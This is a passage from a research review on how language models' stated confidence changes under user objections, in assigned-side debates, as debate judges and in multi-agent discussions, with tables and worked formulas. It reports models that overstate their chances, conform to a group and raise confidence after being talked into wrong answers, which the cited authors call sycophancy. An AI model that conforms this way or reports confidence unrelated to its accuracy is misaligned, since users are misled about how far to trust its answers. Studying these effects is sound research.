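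Jhang noticed this after seeing the results and did not test it formally. Still, it suggests that models don't always overreact to unfavourable information. The prompts contained a fact about a scene, but no rival answer or adviser.

### Confidence as clues accumulate

The effects of contradiction are easier to interpret when compared with conversations in which nobody disagrees. In *Confidence Estimation for LLMs in Multi-turn Interactions*, Zhang and colleagues gave four open models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 families one clue after another and measured each model's confidence in its best guess at every turn.

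InfoECE is the distance between average confidence and accuracy at each stage of the conversation, averaged over the stages. For percentages that the models stated directly, it ranged from 39 to 75 points. When Llama 3.1 8B guessed cities, for example, its average confidence in one comparison was 88%, although it got only about 15% of guesses right overall. Because InfoECE compares averages, it doesn't measure discrimination.

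The researchers also expect confidence to rise as clues accumulate. This is consistent with the martingale property, which applies to a fixed claim. Here the model can change its guess at every turn, and the probability of whichever answer currently looks best should rise on average as the clues rule out others.

Kendall's τ measures the trend in confidence, and is 1 if confidence rises at every turn and 0 if it rises and falls equally often. When models stated their confidence directly as a percentage, τ ranged from −0.07 to 0.73. On the city questions, a real clue raised Llama 3.1 70B's stated confidence by 12.5 points, while a placebo raised it by 2.4. In Qwen2.5-7B, a real clue lowered confidence by 9 points.

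Across five ways of measuring confidence, real clues changed confidence by a statistically significant amount in 27 of 40 comparisons, and placebos did so in 18. An extra turn can therefore change a model's confidence even if it contains no information, so experiments on objections need a control in which the user replies without adding information.

One measure did respond properly to placebos. The researchers asked the model whether the clues were sufficient to show that its guess was the only possible answer, and read the token probability of "yes". For Llama 3.1 70B on the city questions, this probability fell from 14% to 3% after a placebo, and the measure's InfoECE was only 5 points. It differs from a stated probability that the guess is correct, because a guess can be correct even when the clues leave several cities open.

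### When a lower probability is a better one

Suppose an objection lowers every stated probability by the same amount $d$ and the answers stay the same. The Brier score then changes by

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i\bigl[(p_i-d-o_i)^2-(p_i-o_i)^2\bigr] = d\,(d-2\,\text{gap}),$$

where the gap is the model's overconfidence before the objection. The score improves only if the fall is less than twice the gap. For the eleven models that Michael and colleagues tested, with their average gap of nine points, a uniform fall of more than 18 points would have been worse than no change. On the logic puzzles, with a gap of 25 points, the limit would have been 50.

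In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, opposing advice lowered Gemma's probability for its first answer by about 48 percentage points compared with no advice. If a user's objection without reasons lowered stated probabilities as much, it would improve the Brier score only where a model was overconfident by more than 24 points.

To also improve discrimination, an objection must lower confidence in wrong answers more than in right ones. Evidence that models abandon answers more readily when they are unsure suggests this might happen, provided their initial confidence was informative. Gemma's rescaled token probabilities separated right from wrong answers well, with an AUROC of 0.88, so the answers it abandoned most readily were also more likely to be wrong. Small models whose stated confidence is barely better than chance would mostly abandon answers at random. If an objection moves confidence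 in every answer to about 60%, regardless of where it started, that confidence no longer helps distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

The effect is harder to see when a model changes some of its answers. Suppose a well-calibrated model answers 100 questions with two options each. It states 95% on 60 answers, of which 57 are right, and 65% on the other 40, of which 26 are right. Someone then objects to every answer. The model keeps its first 60 answers but lowers its confidence in them to 85%. It switches its answers to the other 40 questions and states 70% for the new ones.

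| | Right | Mean stated | AUROC | Brier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the objections | 83 | 83% | 0.76 | 0.120 |
| After, judged by current answers | 71 | 79% | 0.85 | 0.175 |
| After, judged by first answers | 83 | 63% | 0.76 | 0.175 |

The model has replaced 26 right answers with wrong ones, and it is less confident in the new answers. This makes it seem better at telling right from wrong when it is judged by its current answers. Judged by its first answers, it has not improved and has become 20 points underconfident.

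A similar effect may explain a result from Tran. After a persuasive message, the AUROC of stated confidence rose from 0.56 to 0.73 and its ECE fell from 0.50 to 0.38. Tran argues that the lower ECE doesn't mean better calibration, because stated confidence remained about 30 points below accuracy. The higher AUROC could be a real improvement, or it could arise because the model gave low confidence to answers it had just been talked into. Tracking the model's first answers through the conversation would show which explanation is right.

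Token probabilities, by contrast, became less reliable in the same conversations. Their ECE rose from 0.23 to 0.41, and their AUROC fell from about 0.85 to 0.63. Tran also fitted a probe to the model's internal activity, which deteriorated in much the same way because its readings rose on wrong answers that the model kept. After the user had spoken, the probe was better at predicting whether the model would keep its answer than whether the answer was true. Because token probabilities and stated probabilities moved in opposite directions, the errors that Kumaran and colleagues found in token probabilities may not appear in the numbers a model writes down.

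## Debaters assigned to a side, and the judges who hear them

A user's objection usually lowers a model's confidence, but an opponent's speeches in a formal debate tend not to. When researchers assign two models to opposite sides, both usually become more confident of winning as the debate goes on, even though only one can win. Among judges, who have no side to defend, people become more accurate as well as more confident, while AI models hardly change their confidence even when the debate changes their accuracy.

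### A test that needs no verdict

Prasad and Nguyen held 60 debates among ten models on six policy motions. Each debate had three rounds, and each model bet privately on its own victory after every speech. Only one side can win, so the two sides' chances must add up to 100%. If both state 80%, at least one is overconfident, whoever wins.

The rule is exact only on average. After the opening speeches, each debater has seen its own speech but not its opponent's, so two reasonable debaters could both state 60% in a particular debate. Over many debates, however, exactly half of all debaters win. If $p_i$ and $q_i$ are the probabilities that the two sides state in debate $i$, the overconfidence gap over $N$ debates is

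$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_i (p_i + q_i) - \frac{1}{2} .$$

For debaters, the ordinary overconfidence gap is their average stated probability of winning minus an accuracy fixed at 50%. A debater's probability may rise when the debate goes well and fall when it goes badly, but the average over both sides should stay at 50% in every round. If the average rises from round to round despite the opposing arguments, the debaters show confidence escalation.

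### Both sides expect to win

The table gives the average bet after the first and last speeches in three versions of the experiment.

| Opponent | First bet | Last bet | Final gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different model | 72.9% | 83.3% | +33.3 |
| A copy of the same model | 64.1% | 75.2% | +25.2 |
| A copy, with a prompt stating that the odds are even | 50.0% | 57.1% | +7.1 |

In debates between different models, the gap grew from 23 points to 33. To see what this costs, suppose that every debater had stated the average probability $p$. One debater in each debate wins and the other loses, so the Brier score would be

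$$\tfrac12\bigl[(1-p)^2+p^2\bigr] = \tfrac14+\bigl(p-\tfrac12\bigr)^2 .$$

The debaters' Brier score would worsen from 0.302 after the opening speeches to 0.361 after the closing ones, while a debater who always stated 50% would score 0.25. The real bets varied, so the actual scores could be better or worse than these estimates.

A model might reasonably expect to debate better than a different model, although this can't be true of all ten. It has no such advantage against a copy of itself. The average bet was lower in those debates, but it rose by about as much, 11 points. An expected advantage in skill may therefore explain part of a model's initial confidence, but not the increase.

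The third version is the most informative. The models' first bets averaged 50%, so they had accepted that this was their chance of winning, but they then became more confident. Nothing in the speeches could have favoured both sides at once. Gemini 2.0 Flash was an exception, as it did not become more confident in its debates against other models.

In 61.7% of the debates between different models, or 37 of 60, both sides ended up claiming a chance of about 75% or more. Well-calibrated debaters could do this occasionally, but not so often. Suppose that both sides state at least 75% in a share $x$ of debates, and that exactly one side does so in a share $y$. In the first group, only half of these high bets win. Even if every high bet in the second group wins, calibration requires

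$$\frac{x+y}{2x+y} \ge 0.75, \quad\text{so}\quad y \ge 2x .$$

Because $x+y$ can't exceed 1, $x$ can't exceed one third. The observed share was almost twice that limit.

### Could the rise be justified?

The timing of the bets might have inflated them. Each model bet before reading its opponent's latest speech, so it had always seen one more speech from its own side. This imbalance matters less as the debate goes on, because it goes from one speech against none at the first bet to three against two at the last. If it were the main cause of the high bets, confidence should have fallen during the debate, but it rose. No model bet after reading its opponent's closing speech, and a final bet at that point might have been lower.

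The side opposing the motion also had an advantage, winning 71.7% of the debates before a jury of AI models. This partly justified high bets by the opposing side, but the proposing side should have bet correspondingly low. If all the debaters had known only about this advantage, they would have stated about 72% when opposing and 28% when proposing, which still averages 50%. The advantage may come from the jury's preferences or from the particular motions, since there were only six.

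The jury was unanimous in only 38.3% of debates. This makes it harder to tell which debaters had good reason to be confident, and so whether winners bet more than losers. It doesn't weaken the test of whether the bets add up to 100%, because that test uses no verdicts. The disagreement among judges also suggests that many debates were close, and in a close debate both sides should state something near 50%.

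A better objection is that the bets were in dollars, and the amount someone stakes is not necessarily a probability. At even odds, a gambler with a 51% chance of winning maximises expected winnings by staking everything, and one with a 50% chance breaks even on average whatever the stake. A model that reasoned like this could bet $80 even if it put its chance of winning at only 51%. However, models told that their chance was 50% bet $50 on average after the first speech, so they seem to have treated the number as a probability, at least at the start.

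Even if the bets are honest probabilities, they are about who will win the debate, not whether the motion is right. The experiment therefore shows that models misjudge their chances in their own debates. It doesn't show that arguing for a claim makes them believe it, or that their stated probabilities on factual questions would rise in the same way. All ten models date from early 2025 or before, so current models may raise their bets less or more.

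Human debaters also seem to overrate their chances of winning. Prasad and Nguyen give their average estimate as 65%, compared with 72.9% for the models after their opening speeches. The human figure comes from other debates, so the two are only roughly comparable.

### Telling a debater to consider losing

Prasad and Nguyen also prompted each model to consider how it might lose. In debates against a copy of itself, the average bet then rose about 3 points, from 67.0% to 70.1%, compared with 11 points under the ordinary prompt.

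The prompt therefore removed most of the escalation but left most of the overconfidence. The models started 3 points higher than under the ordinary prompt and finished 20 points above 50%. Telling them the odds reduced the final gap to 7 points, but this requires somebody to know the odds.

These averages don't show whether the prompt made debaters who were likely to lose lower their bets more than those who were likely to win, or shifted all bets equally. Answering that requires verdicts, and the jury's disagreements make its verdicts unreliable. The debates that He and colleagues held between a model and its copy don't answer the question either, because an outside reader, rather than the debaters, supplied the probabilities.

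### When models defend their own answers

Opposing arguments can fail to lower a model's confidence even when nobody assigns it a side. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two reasoning models debated questions about cause and effect, each starting from its own answer. Neither model's confidence ever fell below 60%. A model's confidence usually rose considerably when it gave in to its opponent, and did not fall when it defended its earlier answer.

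Here the two stated probabilities don't have to add up to 100%, because both models may end up with the same answer. If they do, both can be right to state 95%, and their agreement is some evidence that the answer is correct. A rise in confidence after persuasion may therefore be reasonable, unlike a rise on both sides of a contest.

In 577 cases, debate also led to the right answer after the first speaker had given a wrong one with more than 90% confidence. Whether debate helped on balance depends on how these corrections compare with the right answers it overturned.

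A model's role may also affect how informative its confidence is. Keramati (2026), in *The Confident Liar*, measured token probabilities in debates between a "constructor" and an "auditor" about how to score work against a rubric. The constructor's confidence was a fairly good guide to serious failures in its reasoning (AUROC 0.804), while the auditor's was a much weaker one (0.634). A single confidence threshold would therefore work less well for the auditor than for the constructor. Since these are token probabilities, the difference may not carry over to the confidence the models would state.

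### People who judge a debate

A judge isn't trying to win, and its answer can be checked against the facts. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* tested judges on little-known facts about science and technology. In one item, the judge had to decide whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which is correct, or explored the technology and found it unviable. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one of the statements in three short speeches. In the consultancy version, a single copy defended one statement.

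The table shows the results for 92 people who judged a debate and 80 who questioned a single adviser.

| | Right before | Right after | Confidence before | Confidence after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | 58.2 | 67.9 | +16.9 | +10.3 |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | 57.4 | 73.4 | +6.2 | +24.6 |

Debate raised judges' confidence by about 10 points and their accuracy by 16, so they became less overconfident. Consultancy, in which judges heard only one side, raised confidence by 16 points and slightly lowered accuracy. These judges ended up more confident than those who heard both sides, but they were right less often.

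The difference comes from how judges changed their minds. After a debate, 19 judges switched from the wrong statement to the right one and 4 switched the other way. After a consultancy, 16 switched to the right statement and 18 to the wrong one. The adviser was evidently persuasive whichever statement it defended, so judges could learn little about the truth from how persuasive it was. Advisers were assigned the false statement half the time, and a judge who took this into account would have given less weight to a good speech that nobody had answered.

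The gaps in the table depend on how people read the confidence scale, which ran from "not at all confident" to "extremely confident" instead of asking for a probability. With two options, someone who is only guessing has a 50% chance of being right but might reasonably report a confidence of 0. If we convert the scale so that 0 means 50% and 100 means 100%, all the gaps become larger, but they change in the same direction as before. Debate still narrows the gap, from 38 points to 26, and consultancy still widens it, from 27 points to 38.

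The size of the benefit is less certain. The debate group happened to start well below chance, which left them more room to improve. Their final accuracy of 57.6% has a standard error of about 5 points, so it is not clearly better than guessing. The 9-point difference in final accuracy between debate and consultancy has a standard error of nearly 8 points. The improvement within the debate group is statistically significant, but it does not show that these judges had become reliable.

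Judges who reported high confidence after a debate were right more often. The researchers pooled these judges with others who had heard a debate before joining a group discussion. Of the whole pool, 61.3% chose the right statement, compared with 75.0% of those who reported a confidence of at least 85. Keeping only these high-confidence judgments would mean discarding nearly three quarters of the total, and even this group was overconfident by at least 10 points. It is also unclear how much the debate contributed to the difference in accuracy, since the same people's confidence may already have been informative beforehand.

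To test whether the debates changed people's understanding of a topic or only their view of one statement, the researchers asked another 89 people a new question after the debate, about a point on the same topic that the debate had not covered. Accuracy rose from 50.6% on the first question to 58.4% on the new one, and confidence rose from 53 to 57, but neither increase was statistically significant.

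### Other studies of human judges

Earlier experiments had similar results. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) had people judge claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Their Brier score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 after a debate and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 after a consultancy. Always answering 50% would score 0.25. Both groups did slightly worse than that before hearing any argument, and only the debate group did slightly better afterward.

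The Brier score also depends on accuracy, so these figures don't show how much of the change came from better calibration. But after a consultancy, the judges were markedly overconfident when they reported high confidence.

This line of research began before language models could debate well. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) used both human and AI debaters, and asked judges for a probability at every turn. The debaters could read a story that the judges could not, so the judges relied on what the debaters revealed. Judges were best calibrated after debates between people, with an ECE of 0.11 for their final probabilities. When judges stated probabilities below 90%, they tended to be underconfident after human debates and overconfident after human consultancies. When they stated probabilities above 90%, they were overconfident in every condition.

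In that study, AI debate had the lowest ECE when it was calculated over all turns instead of only the last. The researchers attribute this to the many judges whose confidence stayed between 50% and 60%, where calibration was better, so the low ECE is not evidence that judges were better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) compared 21 human judges. Their Brier scores varied less from judge to judge after debates than after consultancies, mainly because judges differed so much in how they handled a consultant who defended a wrong answer. The judges were also slightly more confident after debates. An opponent's speech seems to help most when it raises objections the judge would not have thought of alone.

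### AI judges

In the 2026 study of supersonic flight and other topics, AI judges heard the same debates. These results are for judges that started from what they already knew.

| Judge | Right before | Right after | Confidence before | Confidence after | Gap before | Gap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | 86.0 | 84.7 | +0.8 | +5.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | 87.2 | 87.1 | +2.4 | −3.3 |
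| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% | 89.5 | 89.8 | +3.1 | +5.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% | 96.1 | 96.9 | +3.1 | +0.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | 94.6 | 95.4 | +2.8 | +4.1 |

These judges' average confidence moved by at most 1.4 points, up or down, instead of escalating as debaters' confidence does. The judges were close to calibrated before the debate, but their confidence hardly reflected whether the debate had improved or worsened their answers. GPT-5.2 changed 13 wrong answers to right and 2 right answers to wrong, and its average confidence stayed the same. Claude Sonnet 4 changed 5 wrong answers to right and 17 right answers to wrong, and its average confidence fell by only a point.

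Only GPT-5.2's change in accuracy was statistically significant, so the table is stronger evidence that confidence stays the same than that debate harms Claude's accuracy or improves Gemini's. Average confidence could also stay the same while confidence rose on some answers and fell on others.

The gains may be small partly because these judges already knew most of the facts. In the earlier experiments with a hidden story, debate supplied information that the judge could not get elsewhere. The researchers also suggest that debate works best when the judge is weaker than the debaters but still able to follow them. They did not vary the difference in ability directly, and they call this explanation tentative.

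To create some judges who started out wrong, the researchers wrote a general belief about the topic into each judge's system prompt. Half of the judges received a true belief and half a false one, for example that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. In the same prompt, the researchers told the judges to revise the belief if the debate gave them strong enough reasons.

Debate then lowered the average confidence of all five models, whether or not their answers improved. With a true belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 86.4% to 99.5%, but its confidence fell from 86.6 to 80.3, which left it underconfident by 19 points. With a false belief, its accuracy fell from 16.7% to 5.6%, but its confidence fell by less than it had with a true belief, from 77.2 to 75.2. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with a false belief rose from 3.5% to 20.2% while its confidence fell from 94.3 to 87.8, so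 its overconfidence shrank from 91 points to 68.

Before the AI judges on a panel had talked to one another, their confidence depended more on the belief supplied in their prompt than on whether their answer was correct. Agreeing with that belief added 10 points to a judge's confidence, while being correct added 3.5. Judges given a true belief therefore appeared excellent at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.89. Among judges given a false belief, the AUROC was 0.10 to 0.37, meaning that they were usually more confident in their wrong answers than in their right ones.

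These judges are artificial, and some may have kept the false belief because they took the prompt as an instruction to play a role. The result is still a reason to interpret AUROC cautiously, because a judge's confidence may separate right answers from wrong ones only because its starting beliefs happen to be true. On questions where it holds a common misconception, the judge could be more confident in wrong answers than in right ones.

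### The order of the arguments

Each debate had two versions, one with the argument for the true statement first in every round and one with it second. The order greatly affected the accuracy of small open models. Without any belief in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B was right 83.3% of the time when the true side came first and 42.4% when it came second. For Gemma 3 4B, the figures were 67.7% and 27.3%.

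Because each judge chose between two statements, these percentages also show how often it sided with the first speaker. Gemma did so 67.7% of the time when the first speaker was right and 72.7% when the first speaker was wrong, so its choices after the debate gave no useful information about which statement was true. Llama sided with the first speaker 83.3% of the time when that speaker was right and 57.6% when that speaker was wrong, so its choices did give some information, which came from either the arguments or its training.

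Before the debates, Gemma was right 72.3% of the time. Averaged over both orders, its accuracy fell to 47.5%, but its average confidence stayed above 93 in every version of the experiment. The debates so widened the gap between its confidence and its accuracy from at least 21 points to at least 46.

Claude Sonnet 4 showed no clear effect of order. Earlier work by some of the same researchers found that judges favoured the second speaker when debaters took turns instead of writing simultaneously, so a fixed correction for speaking first would fail in some debates. Running each debate in both orders cancels the bias in the average accuracy and identifies the verdicts that depend on order. A judge's confidence of 93 means very little for those verdicts.

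## Groups of models that exchange answers and reasons

Models that discuss a question without a side to defend tend to agree more afterwards, but not because they have become better at recognising which answers are right. In small models, stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones less well after a discussion than after each model checks its own work alone. The effect of discussion on accuracy varies, and some newer models become considerably more accurate.

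### How a discussion works

In the usual protocol, several agents, often copies of one model, first answer a question independently. They then all revise their answers at the same time for a fixed number of rounds, and a majority vote determines the group's answer.

Protocols differ in what the agents show each other. In *Debate or Vote*, agents see only each other's answers and reasons. *Hear Both Sides* (2026) adds a score calculated from the token probabilities of each answer. In *From Debate to Decision* (2026), every agent states a probability for every option in every round, after reading a summary of the others' reasoning and probabilities. This lets researchers track the probability an agent gives its first answer through every round.

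A group can do better than one model even if its members never communicate. If five agents are each right 60% of the time on two-option questions and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote is right 68% of the time. An agent may also improve simply because it gets a second attempt. To measure the effect of the exchange, a study should therefore compare the group's results after discussion with a vote on the first answers and with agents that revise alone. According to *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, recent work suggests that the gains from discussion are unstable and often come from combining answers.

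### The martingale theorem

*Debate or Vote* explains this with a mathematical model that treats each agent as an urn of coloured balls. Each colour stands for a possible answer, and the share of balls in that colour is the probability that the agent gives that answer. After each round, the agent adds one ball of the matching colour for every answer it has read, including its own.

Suppose an agent's urn contains $S$ balls, and a share $p$ of them stands for the right answer. The agent reads $n$ answers, of which $c$ are right. Its new belief in the right answer is

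$$p' = \frac{pS + c}{S + n} .$$

The theorem's one condition is that the agents whose answers this agent reads have the same average belief in the right answer as the agent itself. The expected number of right answers among the $n$ answers is then $np$, so the expected new belief is $(pS + np)/(S+n) = p$. The belief may rise or fall in any one discussion, but on average it stays the same.

Suppose three identical agents discuss whether Venice or Toronto is further north. Each has three balls for Venice and two for Toronto, so each starts with a 60% belief in Venice, the right answer.

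| Agents that answer Venice | Chance of this | New belief in Venice |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 21.6% | 75% |
| 2 | 43.2% | 62.5% |
| 1 | 28.8% | 50% |
| 0 | 6.4% | 37.5% |

The belief rises in almost two thirds of discussions, but it falls further in the rest, and the average is exactly 60%.

Identical agents that all read each other's answers meet the condition, as do agents that read only their own answers. Agents arranged in a line or a ring, each reading only its neighbours' answers, may fail to meet it after the first round because they have read different answers.

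Agents that differ in ability don't meet the condition individually. If one agent starts at 60% and two start at 90%, all with five balls, the weakest should rise to 67.5% on average and the other two should fall to about 86%, so the group's average stays at 80%. But the average can rise if the more accurate agents are also harder to persuade. Suppose an agent at 60% with five balls exchanges answers with an agent at 90% with fifty. The first should rise to about 64%, while the second should hardly change.

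### What the theorem leaves open

The researchers estimate the agents' beliefs from accuracy, not from stated probabilities. The theorem would still hold if an agent stated 95% in every round while its probability of being right stayed at 60%, or if it became more confident from round to round. The theorem therefore doesn't predict whether discussion makes stated probabilities better or worse calibrated.

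The result also differs from the martingale property of a rational reasoner, whose expected probability stays the same when averaged over both possible truths. If Venice is the right answer, real evidence should raise the probability of Venice on average. In the earlier example of a source that is right 80% of the time, a rational reasoner that starts at 70% for Venice will, on average, rise to about 80% if Venice is right and fall to about 48% if Toronto is. If the agents' expected belief in the right answer never changes, that is a sign that they are learning nothing from each other.

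The researchers conclude that essentially all of the benefit comes from majority voting. In the three-agent example, a vote on the first answers is right 64.8% of the time, and a vote after one round of discussion is right 64.2% of the time, because discussion makes the agents' mistakes more correlated and so less likely to cancel. But if the agents start with a 40% belief in the right answer, one round improves the vote's accuracy from 35.2% to 35.8%. The theorem therefore does not rule out that discussion can beat a vote alone.

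The experiments mostly support the conclusion about voting. Five copies of Qwen2.5-7B answered questions from seven tests, including maths, medicine and common sense. Average accuracy was 72.1% for a single copy, 76.9% for a vote without discussion, 73.8% for a vote after two rounds of discussion and 70.5% for a vote after five. Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern.

The evidence for a constant belief is weaker. The researchers describe the agents' average accuracy as essentially flat from round 1 to round 5, but Qwen's fell from 49% to 40% on formal logic. The figures also seem to start after the first exchange, by which time much of the change may already have happened. On arithmetic, a single Qwen agent got 81% right, while the agents in round 1 averaged 54%.

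Average accuracy can stay flat while beliefs on individual questions change predictably. If discussion raised the agents' accuracy from 80% to 90% on easy questions and lowered it from 20% to 10% on an equal number of hard ones, average accuracy would stay at 50%, but the changes would be entirely predictable. The Martingale Score measures this kind of entrenchment.

### When confidence carries information

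Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, extend the model by weighting each answer by its stated confidence, so an answer at 90% adds 0.9 of a ball. They show that if right answers tend to come with higher confidence than wrong ones, the expected belief in the right answer rises.

If the three agents in the example state 90% when they answer Venice and 50% when they answer Toronto, their expected belief in Venice rises from 60% to 63.6% in one round. If they state 90% whichever answer they give, it stays at 60%. So the gain depends on discrimination rather than calibration. If the agents were more confident in wrong answers, discussion would lower their expected belief in the correct one.

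The published proof assumes that an average of ratios equals the ratio of the averages. The result can therefore fail when confidence varies a lot and each round adds many balls relative to the number already in the urn. It is a good approximation when each round changes beliefs only slightly.

Small models often state nearly the same confidence for every answer, so Zhu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B to state informative confidence on a scale from 0 to 10 and to take other agents' confidence into account. During training, the agents began to ignore each other and give only a final answer. The researchers therefore rewarded phrases such as "I agree" and "but I think".

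To separate the effect of confidence from that of the extra training, they also trained models to combine answers without using confidence. When both versions started from a deliberately varied set of first answers, the one that used confidence was more accurate in 15 of 16 comparisons, by an average of 1.6 points. This supports the theory, but the gain is small, and accuracy can improve without the stated probabilities improving.

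Lin and Hooi's ConfMAD (2025) instead adjusts the confidence scores after the model produces them, then shows them to the other agents. *Hear Both Sides* cites ConfMAD as evidence that sharing confidence improves group reasoning, while Zhu and colleagues call the improvements from it and a similar method limited.

### Ten small models: more agreement, less discrimination

In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) measured stated confidence directly. They formed groups of ten copies of Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B or Ministral-3-8B, and gave them school maths problems with unusually large numbers and multiple-choice questions from university subjects such as physics and accounting. In each of three rounds, every copy gave a short explanation, an answer and a confidence from 0 to 100. From the second round, it also saw the other nine copies' responses, with the most confident first.

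In a control called self-correction, each agent received the same request to revise but saw only its own previous answer. The table compares confidence after the third round. The last two columns show how much higher average confidence was on right answers than on wrong ones.

| | Overconfidence gap, alone | Overconfidence gap, discussion | Right minus wrong, alone | Right minus wrong, discussion |
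|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, maths | 43.7 | 41.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Ministral, maths | 60.6 | 83.7 | 5.9 | 1.9 |
| Llama, maths | 56.0 | 52.4 | 9.3 | 7.4 |
| Qwen, university subjects | 31.3 | 35.2 | 4.2 | 1.4 |
| Ministral, university subjects | 34.7 | 39.9 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Llama, university subjects | 43.4 | 40.9 | 3.1 | 1.5 |

Compared with self-correction, discussion narrowed the difference in confidence between right and wrong answers in all six cases. The overconfidence gap rose in three cases and fell in three. The changes in this gap came mostly from accuracy, because average confidence under the two methods never differed by more than 1.6 points. On the maths problems, for example, Ministral stated about 98% confidence either way, but its agents got 37% right alone and 14% right after discussion.

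The difference between two averages is a cruder measure of discrimination than AUROC. In the first round, before any exchange, between 78% and 96% of the confidence scores were exactly 100, which leaves little room for a difference between the averages. Confidence was therefore already a weak signal before discussion. Qwen's first-round confidence averaged 99.1 on right answers and 97.6 on wrong ones. With a difference that small, one round of confidence-weighted discussion in the urn example would raise the expected belief by only about 0.1 points.

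Bertalanič and Fortuna attribute the narrower difference to sycophancy, arguing that agents become more confident when they follow the group, whether or not the group is right. Another of their controls casts doubt on this explanation. When the agents read reasoning about unrelated problems, the difference was also narrower than with self-correction in all six cases, and about as narrow as after a real discussion. The longer prompt, rather than pressure to agree, may have influenced the agents.

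The answers provide better evidence of conformity. On the university subjects, 82% of Qwen agents gave the group's most common answer after self-correction, 81% after reading unrelated material and 90% after discussion. For Llama, the shares were 64%, 62% and 80%. In a separate test with Qwen, agreement rose from 82% when each agent saw two others to 90% when each saw nine, while the group's accuracy stayed at about 60%.

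The researchers also report a "modal sycophancy rate", which is how often an agent gave the most common answer from the previous round. It reached 85.5% for Qwen on the university subjects. The name is misleading, because 87% of Qwen agents already agreed before they had seen any other answers. Most of the 85.5% may therefore be agents that kept their answer.

When agents agree more, a majority vote corrects fewer of their mistakes. After self-correction on the maths problems, individual Qwen agents were right 54.0% of the time and their majority vote 61.0%, a gain of seven points. After discussion, individual agents were right slightly more often, at 56.1%, but their majority vote reached only 58.8%, a gain of less than three points. The urn model predicts this kind of loss, because shared information makes the agents' mistakes more alike.

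This also makes agreement a poor measure of confidence after a discussion. Qwen's agreement on the university subjects was 90%, but the group got only 61% right, so treating agreement as the probability that the group was right would have overstated its accuracy by 29 points. After self-correction, it would have overstated accuracy by 15 points.

Ministral agents did not converge in this way on the maths problems. The group's accuracy was 20.7% after discussion, compared with 48.3% after self-correction. Agents that had a right answer abandoned it 70% of the time after reading the others' responses, yet the group agreed less than after self-correction, so discussion can fail because agents become confused as well as because they conform.

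### A newer model judging the same evidence

The three small models predate the current generation, so *More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026) is a useful comparison. Three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat, acting as a sceptic, an advocate and a subject expert, judged whether a passage of evidence supported a claim. They judged independently in the first round, then read each other's arguments and could revise their verdicts in the second.

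The models' confidence in the second round had a correlation of 0.69 with their first-round confidence but only 0.10 with whether the verdict was right. Verdicts stated with 60% to 70% confidence were right 63% of the time, while those stated with 90% or more were right only about 58% of the time, making them overconfident by more than 30 points.

All three agents saw the same evidence, so a reasonable agent would change its confidence only if another agent pointed out something it had missed. A high correlation between rounds is therefore not a fault in itself. The problem is that the agents' initial confidence was hardly related to accuracy.

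Ji gives an AUROC for confidence of 0.535 in round one and 0.606 in round two. The round-one label is ambiguous, because "R1" in the results tables refers to a single GPT-5 mini used as a reference system. The 0.535 more likely describes the panel's first round, since the passage is about how the agents' confidence persists between rounds. If so, discussion slightly improved discrimination, which remained weak. If the figure describes GPT-5 mini, the comparison is between two models and does not measure the effect of discussion.

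The mismatched reference also makes the accuracy results hard to interpret. Across six sets of questions, the panel's accuracy ranged from 8.5 points above GPT-5 mini's to 4.4 points below it. The largest gain, on claims from Wikipedia, became a loss of 1.3 points when the reference was a reasoning model. Ji acknowledges that measuring the effect of discussion would require a single GPT-5.5 Chat judge as the reference.

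Comparisons within the panel don't have this problem. Second-round arguments were usually close in meaning to what the agents had already read. The advocate and the expert also tended to make the same mistakes, with a correlation from 0.67 to 0.93 depending on the questions, so their agreement was often little more informative than one opinion. The sceptic was more independent on some sets of questions, but it could not overrule the other two.

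### Evidence that discussion helps

Discussion can also correct many mistakes. In *Measuring Collapse and Correction in Homogeneous-Panel LLM Debate*, Li, Liu and Yuen (2026) had three copies of a model answer a multiple-choice question and then discuss it for three rounds. They counted collapses, in which a right majority became wrong, and corrections, in which a wrong majority became right. In 6,525 discussions among open models, they found 251 collapses and 804 corrections, which raised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points over a vote on the first answers.

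The balance between collapses and corrections depends on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B changed their answers about equally often, but Claude's groups lost 2% of their correct majorities, compared with 8% for Llama's. On 198 expert-level science questions, DeepSeek V4 Flash had 10 collapses and 47 corrections.

Reasoning models also showed changes in both directions. In the results below, the groups were undecided on questions where the vote was tied.

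| Model and test | Right before | Right after | Right majorities lost | Wrong majorities corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, low effort, general exam | 69.2% | 73.3% | 43 of 1,384 | 78 of 488 |
| gpt-oss-20b, medium effort, general exam | 74.6% | 77.0% | 33 of 1,491 | 49 of 402 |
| Qwen3-32B, general exam | 75.4% | 76.3% | 9 of 754 | 7 of 212 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B, general exam | 47.2% | 47.2% | 87 of 472 | 42 of 344 |
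| gpt-oss-20b, low effort, hard maths | 87.2% | 92.6% | 7 of 1,155 | 20 of 61 |

Much of the gain came from resolving ties. On the hard maths problems, gpt-oss-20b's groups got 71 more questions right after discussion. Corrections minus collapses account for 13 of these, and the other 58 came from questions on which the group had been undecided.

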